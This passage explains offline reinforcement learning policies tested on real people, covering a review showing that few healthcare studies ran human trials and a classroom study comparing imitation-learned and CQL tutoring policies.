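Few of these policies have reached patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026, and found that 45 evaluated their policies only on old records. Two used simulated patients and three included a human trial. The trials covered insulin for type 2 diabetes, electrical brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery.

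Frost and colleagues classify the policies in all three trials as reinforcement learning, so none of them tested a policy that simply copies clinicians. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the insulin study as a proof-of-concept trial. Frost and colleagues report that its policy uses a model of the patient, was built on data from two hospitals, and has seven decision windows a day.

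Insulin is a sensible treatment to trial first, because doctors can measure blood glucose within hours and step in if it goes wrong. A trial measuring deaths from sepsis would have to be much larger. If 20% of patients died under one policy and 18% under the other, researchers would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The recent trials of fluids and vasopressors were all far smaller.

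Islam compared the two approaches live in teaching, where mistakes do less harm. The classroom study included 104 students who used tutoring software to learn probability. For each problem, a student could choose to solve it alone, study a worked solution or work through it with the software. One group had an imitation policy, trained on earlier students' own choices, that could override the current student's choice. Another had a CQL policy, trained on the records of 2,716 students with their learning gains as the reward. A third group received the three formats at random.

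The imitation policy overrode 28.2% of students' choices and the CQL policy overrode 66.7%, almost always in favour of a worked solution. After adjustment for starting level, students with the imitation policy scored higher on the final test than the CQL group, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.048 in a one-sided test). They also did better on the other four measures of learning, though not significantly. They spent significantly longer using the software, which might account for some of the gain. The two policies learned from different students' records as well as by different methods, so we can't conclude that imitation itself made the difference.
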